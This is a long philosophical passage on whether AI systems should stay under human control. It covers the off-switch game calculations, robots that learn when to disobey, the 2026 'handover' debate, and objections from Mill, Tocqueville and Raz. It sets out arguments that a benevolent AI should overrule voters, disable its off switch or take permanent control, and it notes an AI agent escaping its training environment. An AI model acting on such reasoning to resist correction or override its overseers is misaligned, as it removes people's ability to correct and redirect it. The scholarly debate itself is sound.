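### Power that is used kindly

These metrics measure unused power but don't show why it matters. The usual philosophical answer comes from Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which defends freedom as non-domination, or not living under anyone's unchecked power, even if it is used kindly. The standard example is a slave whose gentle master may never give a harsh order. The slave is still unfree because the master could give one.

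On this view, if the health service could stop providing home care next week and nobody could make it resume, its patients depend on it continuing to behave well. Its good record therefore does not answer the complaint against it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this argument to friendly AI. The argument gives supporters of the control-based definition a reason to value the power to correct an AI, even if people may never need to use it.

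Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, instead counts power over people as domination only when it is illegitimate, and mostly stays neutral on what makes it so. The paper borrows Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales finds two possible tests in Allen's work. Under the first, power over people is domination unless someone exercises it for their benefit. Under the second, power is not domination if the people subject to it do benefit, even if that was not its purpose.

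A health service that aims at its patients' good and achieves it would pass both tests. Anyone who bases the control-based definition on non-domination must therefore reject both tests and agree with Pettit that the lack of a check is itself wrong. The coach example does not settle the matter in the health service's favour, because the players agreed to the arrangement and could presumably leave the team. Citizens of the fictional country never agreed to theirs and have no other health service to join.

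### Powerful AI and powerless people

Bales shows that AI systems gaining power does not imply that people lose it, because "power" has two meanings. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, and when that power is illegitimate, one side's gain is always the other's disempowerment. But one side can gain power to do things without the other losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover. The familiar argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. It needs further premises to show that people will end up powerless.

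Bales finds these premises demanding in the case of a takeover. The most radical outcomes become plausible mainly if AI systems have goals that cover long periods and vast resources. A takeover through power over humans is also most plausible if force serves the systems better than trade, and if they are strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human interference. Bales considers the existing arguments for such claims speculative.

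Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power, incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People in the fictional country are disenfranchised within its borders but not incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. A control index for Earth's health services might stay at 0.60 or higher in this case even though people would have no say in most of what happened, so any control-based definition has to specify which institutions people must be able to redirect.

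Most of the paper concerns AI systems that actively seize power and do not care about human flourishing. Bales mentions the slower route, in which widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape, but sets it aside. The paper's argument therefore doesn't refute the worked case, but it does show that the AI systems' competence alone could not have caused the control index to fall. The index fell because the particular arrangement left people without the staff, knowledge and enforcement they needed to insist on a different plan. Another country could use equally capable systems, keep its own planners and the practical ability to change suppliers, and still have a control index of 0.60.

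### Objections to a control standard

When a health service ignores every vote, the electorate loses its power to change the service, and each voter loses a share in that power. Critics can say that a voter among millions never controlled the service, and the referendum calculation supports them, since each voter moved the result by about 0.04 percentage points. But while votes counted, people who lost one referendum could still win the next. Voters also benefited from this check even when they did not use it, as people benefit from courts they never enter.

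The objection is stronger against the numbers in the worked case, because the starting value of 0.60 is an assumption. If only one in ten publicly backed attempts to change a real government's course succeeded, a fall to 0.05 would be a much smaller loss than a fall from 0.60. Supporters of the control-based definition would then also have to say that most governments are already misaligned, and some might accept that.

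People can also use control to harm others. Suppose voters tell the health service to stop treating migrants, and it refuses. The control index falls, although the service has arguably behaved better than the voters. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a society losing democratic control. Supporters could reply that their definition covers when institutions are misaligned, not how people should use their power, so the voters are to blame for a cruel order. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't address the harm to the migrants.

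A better reply is that people can bind themselves in advance. If they have adopted a constitution that forbids such orders, and can amend it by a slower procedure, a service that refuses the orders is carrying out their earlier decision. The index should then leave out attempts that the people's own rules prohibit. This reply holds only while the amendment procedure works. If AI-run courts interpreted the constitution and no amendment ever took effect, people would no longer control the constitution.

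Heitzig and Potham's way of combining scores gives minorities more direct but limited protection. A gain to one person who already has a choice can never make up for taking away another person's last choice, but gains to several people can. If three people have one bit each and one of them loses it, the total still rises when the other two each gain more than one bit. A system that followed their objective would also sometimes have to overrule the majority, so using that objective to define control would mean giving up some collective control to protect individuals.

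A country's people might be able to steer its institutions and still be miserable. Supporters of this kind of definition need not call those institutions aligned, because they treat control as necessary but not sufficient. Unless they add another condition, though, their definition can only be used to identify misaligned systems.

They can add that such a country should be rare, because people who can change an institution that hurts them usually will. If the misery continues, voters may lack information, or no available plan may work. Or their votes may change the published plans but not what happens in the wards, in which case the index was too high. This defence is plausible, but it treats control as a means to welfare, and it depends on how people behave.

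### Two statements of 30 November 2026

OpenAI and the British government adopted human control as a standard on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

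Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes OpenAI's proposal that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It also says that in September it temporarily halted work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say in its post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

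OpenAI uses the word "aligned" differently from supporters of a control-based definition. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In OpenAI's sense, then, a system can be fully aligned and still escape control. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* also lists human control and alignment with human intent as separate requirements. The dispute over definitions is therefore partly about words. Someone who calls the fictional country's institutions aligned but uncontrolled could support the same laws as someone who calls them misaligned.

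OpenAI names empowerment and control together as its core belief, but the two can conflict, as the disabled pause button shows. In *our principles*, the company says it can imagine periods when it will have to trade off some empowerment.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was responding to the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves with little or no human involvement. During its G20 presidency in 2027, Britain will seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves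 good ends and is kept from bad actors. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, a more specific answer to who should hold control than OpenAI's "people".

Taken literally, neither set of safeguards would clearly apply to the worked case. Britain's first guardrail lets people step in when AI is going wrong, but in the worked case the country's health service is doing well by every welfare indicator, and voters still want to change its course. OpenAI's limits apply to how capable AI systems are, so every system in the country might fall below the limit and be easy to monitor while the institutions as a whole ignored 95 of every 100 attempts to change their course. The country would violate the broader principles that people should remain in control and that humans should always retain control, but neither principle includes a test for this kind of loss.

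### Requiring more than one thing

The simplest mixed definition requires both welfare and control. Britain's first guardrail comes close, since it requires that AI do what people want and that people be able to intervene. Under such a definition, the miserable but steerable country and the worked case both count as misaligned. This removes one of the control-based definition's two difficulties, but supporters must still call institutions misaligned when nearly everyone living under them has gained. They also need a minimum level for each condition. Without some way to compare shortfalls, they can't say whether a country with outcomes of 0.80 and control of 0.05 is better or worse than one with 0.40 and 0.60.

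A second approach requires control only until AI systems have earned trust. It explains why people should keep the power to correct AI now, without requiring them to keep it forever. OpenAI's proposal also relaxes a restriction as confidence grows, but that restriction is the cap on capability, and people are supposed to stay in control throughout.

Evidence that a system deserves trust is hard to get, because the system builds its record while people can still correct it and may not behave as well once they can't. The health service behaved well in year one, when a referendum could change its plans, but voters could not have known from that alone how it would behave once referendums stopped working. Nobody in the fictional country ever decided that its institutions had earned trust, so under this definition they are misaligned in year twenty. If a careful audit the following year found that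 they deserved trust, they would no longer count as misaligned, even though nothing in the hospitals had changed.

A third approach accepts the loss of control if people gave informed consent to it, as the basketball team did. The worked case includes no such vote, so its institutions fail this test too. But suppose that in year five, after an honest public debate, 80% of voters had approved a permanent handover. The institutions could then count as aligned under the consent requirement, but not under the control-based definition. The other 20% would not have consented, nor would anyone born later. Even those who voted yes could have known only roughly what they were agreeing to, since the systems would be deciding questions for decades that nobody had yet thought of. A new vote every ten years would address much of this problem, provided that a "no" took effect, but then people would still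 have control.

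## The case for letting a benevolent AI overrule people

Some people would say that the fictional country's health service was right to ignore the home-care referendum. They assume that the service knows better than voters which plan will keep patients alive, and that it uses this knowledge for the patients' good. If so, following the voters when they disagree with the service will usually leave more people ill or dead. Defenders of AI rule add that nobody should let others die to preserve voters' right to make a decision.

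If hospital care saves 500 more lives a year than home care, a service that defers for ten years to voters who prefer home care lets 5,000 more people die. Anyone who wants the service to defer has to justify those deaths. The argument goes back at least to Plato, who compared democracy to a ship whose sailors ignore the only person who can navigate.

Few people would object if the service published its forecast and left voters free to choose home care anyway. But defenders of AI rule want the service to overrule voters even after they have read the forecast and disagreed.

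Overruling a majority is not always paternalism. A patient who refuses an operation mostly risks her own life, but a voter who backs home care also decides for patients who would be safer in hospital. John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism toward adults but allowed society to stop people from harming others. A defender of AI rule could agree with Mill and still want an AI system to overrule majorities, much as courts now do when a majority threatens a minority.

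### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) fits this argument well. Raz holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second person would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a patient who wants to recover has a reason to avoid dangerous combinations of drugs. If she avoids more of them by following her pharmacist than by reading the research herself, the pharmacist has authority over her on that subject.

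His instructions should also replace her own judgment on the matter. If she followed them only when she agreed with them, she would make all the mistakes she would have made alone. On this account, authority doesn't depend on consent, so an AI system that judged better than everyone on every subject might seem to have authority over everyone.

Raz's conditions are harder to meet than that suggests. An authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. If many patients have good reason to want to die at home, a health service that considers only survival is not serving them, however accurate its forecasts. Authority also varies by person and by subject, so a professional pharmacologist may owe the government's drug advice less deference than her neighbour does.

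Raz also recognised that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A matchmaking system might choose spouses better than people do, but few people would conclude that they had to marry whomever it chose. The dispute about the health service is partly about whether choosing a country's health plan is more like choosing a drug dose or choosing a spouse. Raz's account does not settle this, because applying it requires already knowing how much deciding for oneself matters.

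The philosopher David Estlund raised another objection: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The pharmacist may be right about the pills, but that doesn't entitle him to enter the patient's home and make her swallow them. Supporters of AI rule need a further premise to show that good judgment confers a right to impose it. The most likely one is that someone has to decide for everybody, since a country can't run two national health plans at once, and that the best judge should be the one to decide. Defenders of democracy answer that when people must share one decision and disagree about it, each has a claim to an equal say.

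### The analogy with self-driving cars

Supporters of AI rule often compare it with self-driving cars. The Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) describes the comparison as part of a debate about Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. Supporters argue that once statistics show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Similarly, they argue, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping it from taking charge would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong.

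Driving suits the argument unusually well. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and researchers can count crashes per million miles for both human and automated drivers. Bad drivers also kill other people, so taking the wheel from them need not be paternalistic. The passenger still chooses where to go. A car's safety record would not justify taking her to the gym when she wanted to go to the pub, even if exercise would do her more good.

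The home-care referendum was partly about what care should aim for. Some voters wanted patients to live longer and thought home care would achieve that, and a better forecast could show that they were wrong. Others accepted slightly shorter lives in exchange for more time at home. No evidence comparable to crash statistics could show that this second group was wrong, because they disagree with the service about the goal.

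A supporter of AI rule can limit the argument to narrower tasks, where the analogy is stronger. Few people want to vote on radiotherapy doses or the timing of flood gates. But enough narrow tasks together amount to a government, and the fictional country's control index fell to 0.05 as it delegated one task after another.

### When deferring to people pays

Two papers by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analyse when an AI whose only goal is human welfare has a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that is uncertain of its plan's value to a human. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to decide whether to stop it.

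If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she stops the plan only if it would harm her. This is true even if the robot is highly confident that the plan is good. But if the robot is completely certain what the plan is worth, it has a reason to wait only if the human never makes a mistake.

A simplified version with invented payoffs shows where the balance lies. A plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and people misjudge it at rate e, whether it is good or bad. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is

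10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If it defers, people approve a good plan with probability 1 − e and wrongly approve a bad one with probability e. A plan they stop is worth nothing. The expected value is then

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring beats acting when p − e > 2p − 1, that is, when e < 1 − p. The AI would be wrong 1 − p of the time if it acted alone, so people's judgment is worth consulting only if they make fewer mistakes than the AI does. The values below assume people are wrong 20% of the time.

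| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 |

If an AI is 99% confident that its plan is good, asking people is worth it only if they are wrong less than 1% of the time. The AI expects their intervention to block many good plans for every bad one. Its only aim in the model is to benefit people, so it can reach this conclusion without being hostile to them or wanting power for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

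The original model doesn't use a fixed error rate. Its humans make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and they let a plan worth U go ahead with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means worse judgment. If β is 5, people wrongly stop a plan worth 1 about 45% of the time, but wrongly stop a plan worth 10 only about 12% of the time. This favours human control, because people in the model almost always catch a disastrous plan. Real voters may do the opposite, since a reform of the whole health service is harder to judge than a change to visiting hours.

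For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper derives the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

E[π′] measures how strongly people's approval responds to the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that they will override the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from people, and the second is the loss from interruptions unrelated to the plan's merits. As the robot becomes certain, σ approaches zero and the benefit disappears. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly notes that a robot has less reason to accept shutdown if it is too certain what a person wants and knows that she is irrational.

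In the game, people's decisions are also the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide alone. The country's health service has millions of medical records, and a referendum adds a single yes or no. The AI might see the vote as a very noisy summary of what it already knows.

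Making the AI more uncertain would restore its reason to defer, but would also make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A health service chooses among an enormous number of possible plans, so the loss there would be large.

### What the calculation leaves out

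The probability p is the AI's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the AI puts the chance that its plans are good at 99% when the true figure is 70%, it expects 9.8 from acting and 7.9 from deferring, so it acts. At the true probability, the expected value of acting is only 4, while that of deferring is 5. The AI can't detect the error from the calculation, because both estimates use the same mistaken probability.

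Assuming that a bad plan does only as much harm as a good plan does good also favours acting. If the AI is 99% sure and people are wrong 20% of the time, deferring becomes the better choice once the harm is about 25 times the good. A permanent mistake by the body that runs a country might well be that harmful, but most mistakes in hospital rotas are not. This difference supports a human veto over rare, irreversible choices more than a vote on everything.

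The calculation also gives no value to deciding for oneself. Suppose people gain v from making the decision themselves, whatever the result. Deferring to them is then better if v is greater than 10(e + p − 1). For the 99% case that is 1.9 points, or about a fifth of what a good plan is worth. Someone who accepts non-domination would object to measuring self-government in points, but even if it is measured this way, a moderate value is enough to reverse the conclusion.

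Finally, voters' error rate, e, could fall below 20%. If the AI understands health plans better than voters do, it could explain what it knows, and better-informed voters would make fewer mistakes. If e fell below 1% in the 99% case, overruling people would gain nothing. This weakens the argument that an AI with superior judgment should rule, because it could advise voters instead. The objection would fail if voters ignored good advice, or if the AI became so persuasive that they approved whatever it proposed.

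*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a system can have every reason to protect people's welfare and no reason to protect their veto.

### Robots that learn when to disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses a person's many orders to gradually infer what she wants. If she sometimes gives poor orders, the robot that learns can do better than the obedient one, provided that its model of her is correct. The less rational she is, the more it eventually gains by ignoring her mistakes, although her noisy orders also make it learn more slowly.

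Their theorem makes the case for AI rule precise. The best possible robot does at least as well at every step as one that blindly obeys, and the two always behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows the person's orders only when it would have chosen the same actions anyway. An observer would see its obedience fall rather like the country's control index.

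The guarantee depends on the robot knowing which things the person might care about. In simulations, each robot chose among ten actions that differed in ten features. A robot that couldn't see some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

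The country's health service might be benevolent by its own standard, and very good at meeting it, while using a model that includes survival, pain and waiting times but leaves out being at home with one's family. It would then treat every vote for home care as an error, and a larger majority would only make the voters look more mistaken.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. At first the robot obeys every order, but it also infers the person's wishes from each order alone and checks whether it would still have followed that order. If it often would not have, no wishes it can represent explain the person's orders, so it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders this way did better than an ordinary learner when its model of the person's wishes was missing features, and about as well when none were missing.

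The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Both sides can therefore cite the paper. A supporter of AI rule can argue that systems in 2026 understand people far better than the simple learners of 2017 did. That argument works only if people can tell when the systems' models are complete enough, and a robot whose model is missing a feature cannot directly observe that it is missing.

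### The handover dispute of late 2026

In October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, and a dispute that had mostly been confined to AI research became public. According to Michael Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), Alexander distinguishes two views. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverism is the view that human interests come first, but that putting aligned AI systems in control may be the best way to serve them. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. On this view, as in Raz's account, power is something people might grant for the service it provides.

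Alexander describes five versions, named "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Parekh places them on a scale that runs from human control as it exists today to "God". In that last version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

A control-based definition would treat these arrangements very differently. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a superhuman AI whose only job is to keep world peace. One aim is to avoid permanently locking in bad values or a bad system of government. Citizens could not start a war, but they could still rewrite their health plans as often as they liked, whereas under "God" they could change the plans only if the AI agreed.

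An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, makes the more ambitious case for handing control to "philosophically reflective" AI systems, on the grounds that they are likelier than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. This argument credits AI with better judgment about ends as well as means, so it would apply even to voters who knew exactly how many deaths home care would cause. To the objection that handover disenfranchises people, the essay replies that continuing as now would disenfranchise more beings, since conscious digital minds might exist in great numbers without rights. This reply supports giving AI systems a share of power, but not the final say.

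The best-known criticism is Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026). She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover, and thinks Alexander favours the "God" version of his own account. She asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and where most of humanity would get to consent. According to Parekh, she also estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the main laboratories holds some version of the view. This is an informed guess based on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco.

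Teslo opens with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects humanity to lose power permanently. He says he would prefer a different outcome, but considers this one much better than everyone dying. He compares AI rule with extinction, whereas the argument about lives lost in hospitals compares it with democracy. Someone can accept his comparison and still think people under a benevolent AI would have lost something important.

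Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this mood a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"*, reported that he urged his audience to reject it in an October lecture at Harvard. He said people in the industry agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. In November he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own.

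If Ball is right, much of the apparent support for handover is a prediction that it will happen. Evidence that handover is likely would not show that it is desirable, though people who believe the prediction may try less hard to prevent handover. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, has denied that the consensus exists.

On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article linked this view to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February that society should hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains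 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He opposes handing government to AI but thinks letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is often clearly desirable. He also compares the question to old debates about autocracy, arguing that faster decisions would not have justified giving up self-government (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its reporting.

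This position holds that people should govern themselves even though doing so can leave them worse off. It therefore rejects AI rule without denying that AI may judge better. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Whatever Amodei privately thinks, his distinction between governing and performing tasks is hard to apply in the worked case. Writing a hospital plan is a task, but a service that writes all the plans and ignores requests to change them is governing.

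Rival executives also rejected handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said society should not accept it. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and OpenAI's statement later that month was consistent with his view. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that nobody on either side has a better plan than handover. He thinks every proposed alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He writes that AI companies know people do not want a handover, but that they offer pleasant phrases about democracy instead of a plan.

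Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones could not endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's essay but notes that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

The complaint is serious for anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control. But it does not show that handover is good, or that institutions would be aligned after a handover. If every available route to superintelligence left people unable to redirect anything, a supporter of the control-based definition could say that all of the routes lead to misalignment and that people should build something less powerful.

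### Mill's good despot and Tocqueville's gentle one

Mill considered a human version of the argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill granted, for the sake of argument, that such a ruler would enforce good laws, choose honest officials and tax people lightly, but he still called the ideal a dangerous mistake.

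Mill's practical objection was that the despot would have to know what every branch of government was doing in every district, and no king would have enough time for that. A large enough network of AI systems could remove that obstacle. His main objection was to what would happen to everyone else. He pictured a ruler of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people", and asked what kind of human beings could develop under such a ruler. He thought that people who can't affect public decisions have little reason to think about them, and that their minds and moral concerns narrow to private life.

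*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a modern example of achieving something without exercising the ability it usually requires. A friend of Zhou's had an AI model optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never speedrun, and had a new world record after a couple of days. The friend set a real record without having to become good at the game. Mill would make a similar point about a country whose health plans improved while its citizens lost the ability to debate them.

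Defenders of AI rule can answer that people could develop their abilities outside politics, in science, sport, art or raising children. Most citizens of present-day democracies spend little time on politics and do not seem stunted. Mill's claim is partly a prediction about human psychology, and he had no evidence from a society with excellent government and a rich private life. But defenders who answer this way concede that an institution that improved health while weakening people's judgment would no longer be serving all their interests.

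Mill himself left an opening for AI rule. He thought despotism could be legitimate over children and over peoples he considered "backward", as long as it prepared them to govern themselves. A superintelligent system might be as far above adults as adults are above children. But Mill's own career shows how rulers can use this exception. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and the empire it served decided for itself when its subjects would be ready. The fictional country's institutions also failed to meet Mill's condition, because they left people less able to govern themselves. By year twenty, few officials could write a health plan.

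Alexis de Tocqueville described a gentler danger in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840): a government that looked after its citizens' pleasures and security so thoroughly that it kept them in "perpetual childhood". It would seldom use violence, but it would cover society with small, complicated rules and do so much for people that it might as well "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

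Tocqueville expected elections to continue. Citizens would accept being looked after because they had chosen their guardians, and would return to dependence after each vote. The worked case is more extreme because its elections no longer change what the institutions do. A defender could say that Tocqueville is complaining about tone, and that sick people would happily let a doctor who cured them treat them as children.

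Tocqueville's further point is harder to answer, and it also bears on Amodei's distinction. He thought people might need freedom more in small matters than in great ones, because they use it every day in small ones. Those who had given up managing their own affairs would soon be unable to choose well who should manage the country. If he is right, a society can't safely automate all its tasks and keep only government for itself, because people acquire the judgment that governing needs by doing those tasks. Tocqueville offers this only as an observation, and some tasks surely matter more than others. People may well learn citizenship from running a school or a local clinic, though not from calculating drug doses.

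### How people could know that a ruler is benevolent

The case for AI rule assumes that the AI is benevolent, and people would have to establish that before relying on it. Raz later made this requirement part of his account of authority. On that account, people can reliably benefit from an authority only if they can reliably tell who has it, so a perfectly wise adviser whom nobody could distinguish from a fraud would not have authority over them.

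Alexander's "God" version has people check the AI to their own satisfaction first. This is awkward for the argument, which assumes that people judge too poorly to run a country but well enough to certify a permanent ruler. Both can be true, since patients who could never perform an operation can still choose a good surgeon by looking up how many of her patients survived. But patients choose among several surgeons, see results within weeks, and can go elsewhere next time, while people certifying a permanent ruler can do none of these things.

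Track records are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a system makes 1,000 major decisions without a disaster, that record shows with 95% confidence only that its disaster rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 such decisions a year would cause about three disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that later decisions resemble earlier ones, which may not be true once people can no longer correct the system. Researchers might get better evidence by examining how the system works internally, but if people could not follow its reasoning, they would need other AI systems to interpret the results.

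Defenders of AI rule reply that people are never certain about human rulers either, yet still give them control of armies. It seems unfair to demand proof from AI while people die under worse governments. But voters need little proof about a politician because they can dismiss that politician in four years. People should require more evidence about a ruler who would be harder to remove, so the comparison with politicians supports giving AI systems a limited term more than a permanent one.

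Whether people should wait for better evidence depends on how much they would learn. For example, an AI might have a 90% chance of being benevolent. Each year of its rule over the next 1,000 years would be one point better than under human rule if it is benevolent, and one point worse if it is not. A permanent handover today has an expected value of 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 800 points. If people wait ten years and find out for certain whether the AI is benevolent, they will hand over control only if it is, for an expected value of 0.9 × 990, or 891 points. If they learn nothing in those ten years and then hand over control, the expected value is 792 points, eight fewer than if they had done so today.

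So delay has a serious downside only if ten more years would teach people very little, or if they could not wait even though they wanted to. Competition between companies and countries could make waiting impossible, as Mowshowitz's complaint suggests. The eight points would also be actual deaths, and a defender of AI rule is right to insist on counting them.

### Consent that nobody can take back

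A free and informed vote for permanent AI rule would answer Teslo's question about consent for those who voted yes. But Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to doubt that even they could make the arrangement binding. Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that society usually respects a person's choices out of regard for his freedom, and a person who sells himself gives up all later use of that freedom.

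The comparison is imperfect because a citizen under benevolent AI rule would keep most of her private freedoms. She would be more like someone who signs away the right ever to change doctors. People sometimes bind themselves for good reasons, as when a gambler asks a casino to ban him. But such a ban protects an aim the gambler still has, and a well-designed ban includes a way to end it. An irreversible handover would bind even people whose aims had changed, including those who had learned that the AI was not what they thought.

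Consent is weaker still across generations. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not dispose of it permanently. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. By his reckoning, a handover approved in the fictional country's first year would have lost its authority before year twenty.

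Few countries have followed Jefferson, and there are good reasons to let one generation bind later ones to some extent. Long-lived constitutions protect minorities and let people make plans. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But it also lets the German people replace it by freely adopting a new one, and its permanent clauses exist to keep later majorities able to govern themselves. A permanent handover of control to an AI would also bind later generations, but it would take that ability away.

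Defenders of AI rule can point out that every generation makes irreversible choices for later ones without their consent, as people did when they burned coal, cleared forests and built cities. Refusing a handover would also affect people who couldn't consent, including those who died of diseases that an AI government would have cured. The absence of consent therefore can't settle the matter alone. But later generations could reverse a refusal if they had the technology for AI rule, whereas they could reverse a permanent handover only if the AI agreed.

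## Futures in which humans live like well-kept pets

A nurse who hides medicine in a stubborn patient's food is acting paternalistically, but the patient still has a life of her own to go back to when she recovers. A dog's owner decides far more, including where the dog lives, whether it breeds and what it is for, such as company, guarding a yard or winning prizes. Even an owner who loves the dog and pays large vet's bills may move to a smaller flat and give it away, and the dog has no say.

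Comparing people under AI rule to pets is a stronger claim than saying that AI would overrule them for their own good. It implies that AI would decide what human lives are for, and could decide differently later. The comparison only partly fits the fictional country. In year twenty, its citizens still choose their own partners, jobs and hobbies, but institutions that nobody can redirect decide what schools prepare children for and which industries survive. Nobody could make those institutions keep the current generous arrangements.

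### From Minsky's pets to Musk's chimpanzees

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made the best-known version of the comparison in *Life* magazine in 1970. He said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky later disputed another quotation in the article, a forecast of human-level machines within eight years, so this one may not be his exact wording.

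In a 1987 interview, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, imagined a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* calls this a warning, but Shannon added that he was rooting for the machines. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also came to like the idea. Snyder (2015) reported that Wozniak stopped fearing replacement by computers because he thought very intelligent machines would know they had to preserve nature, which includes people.

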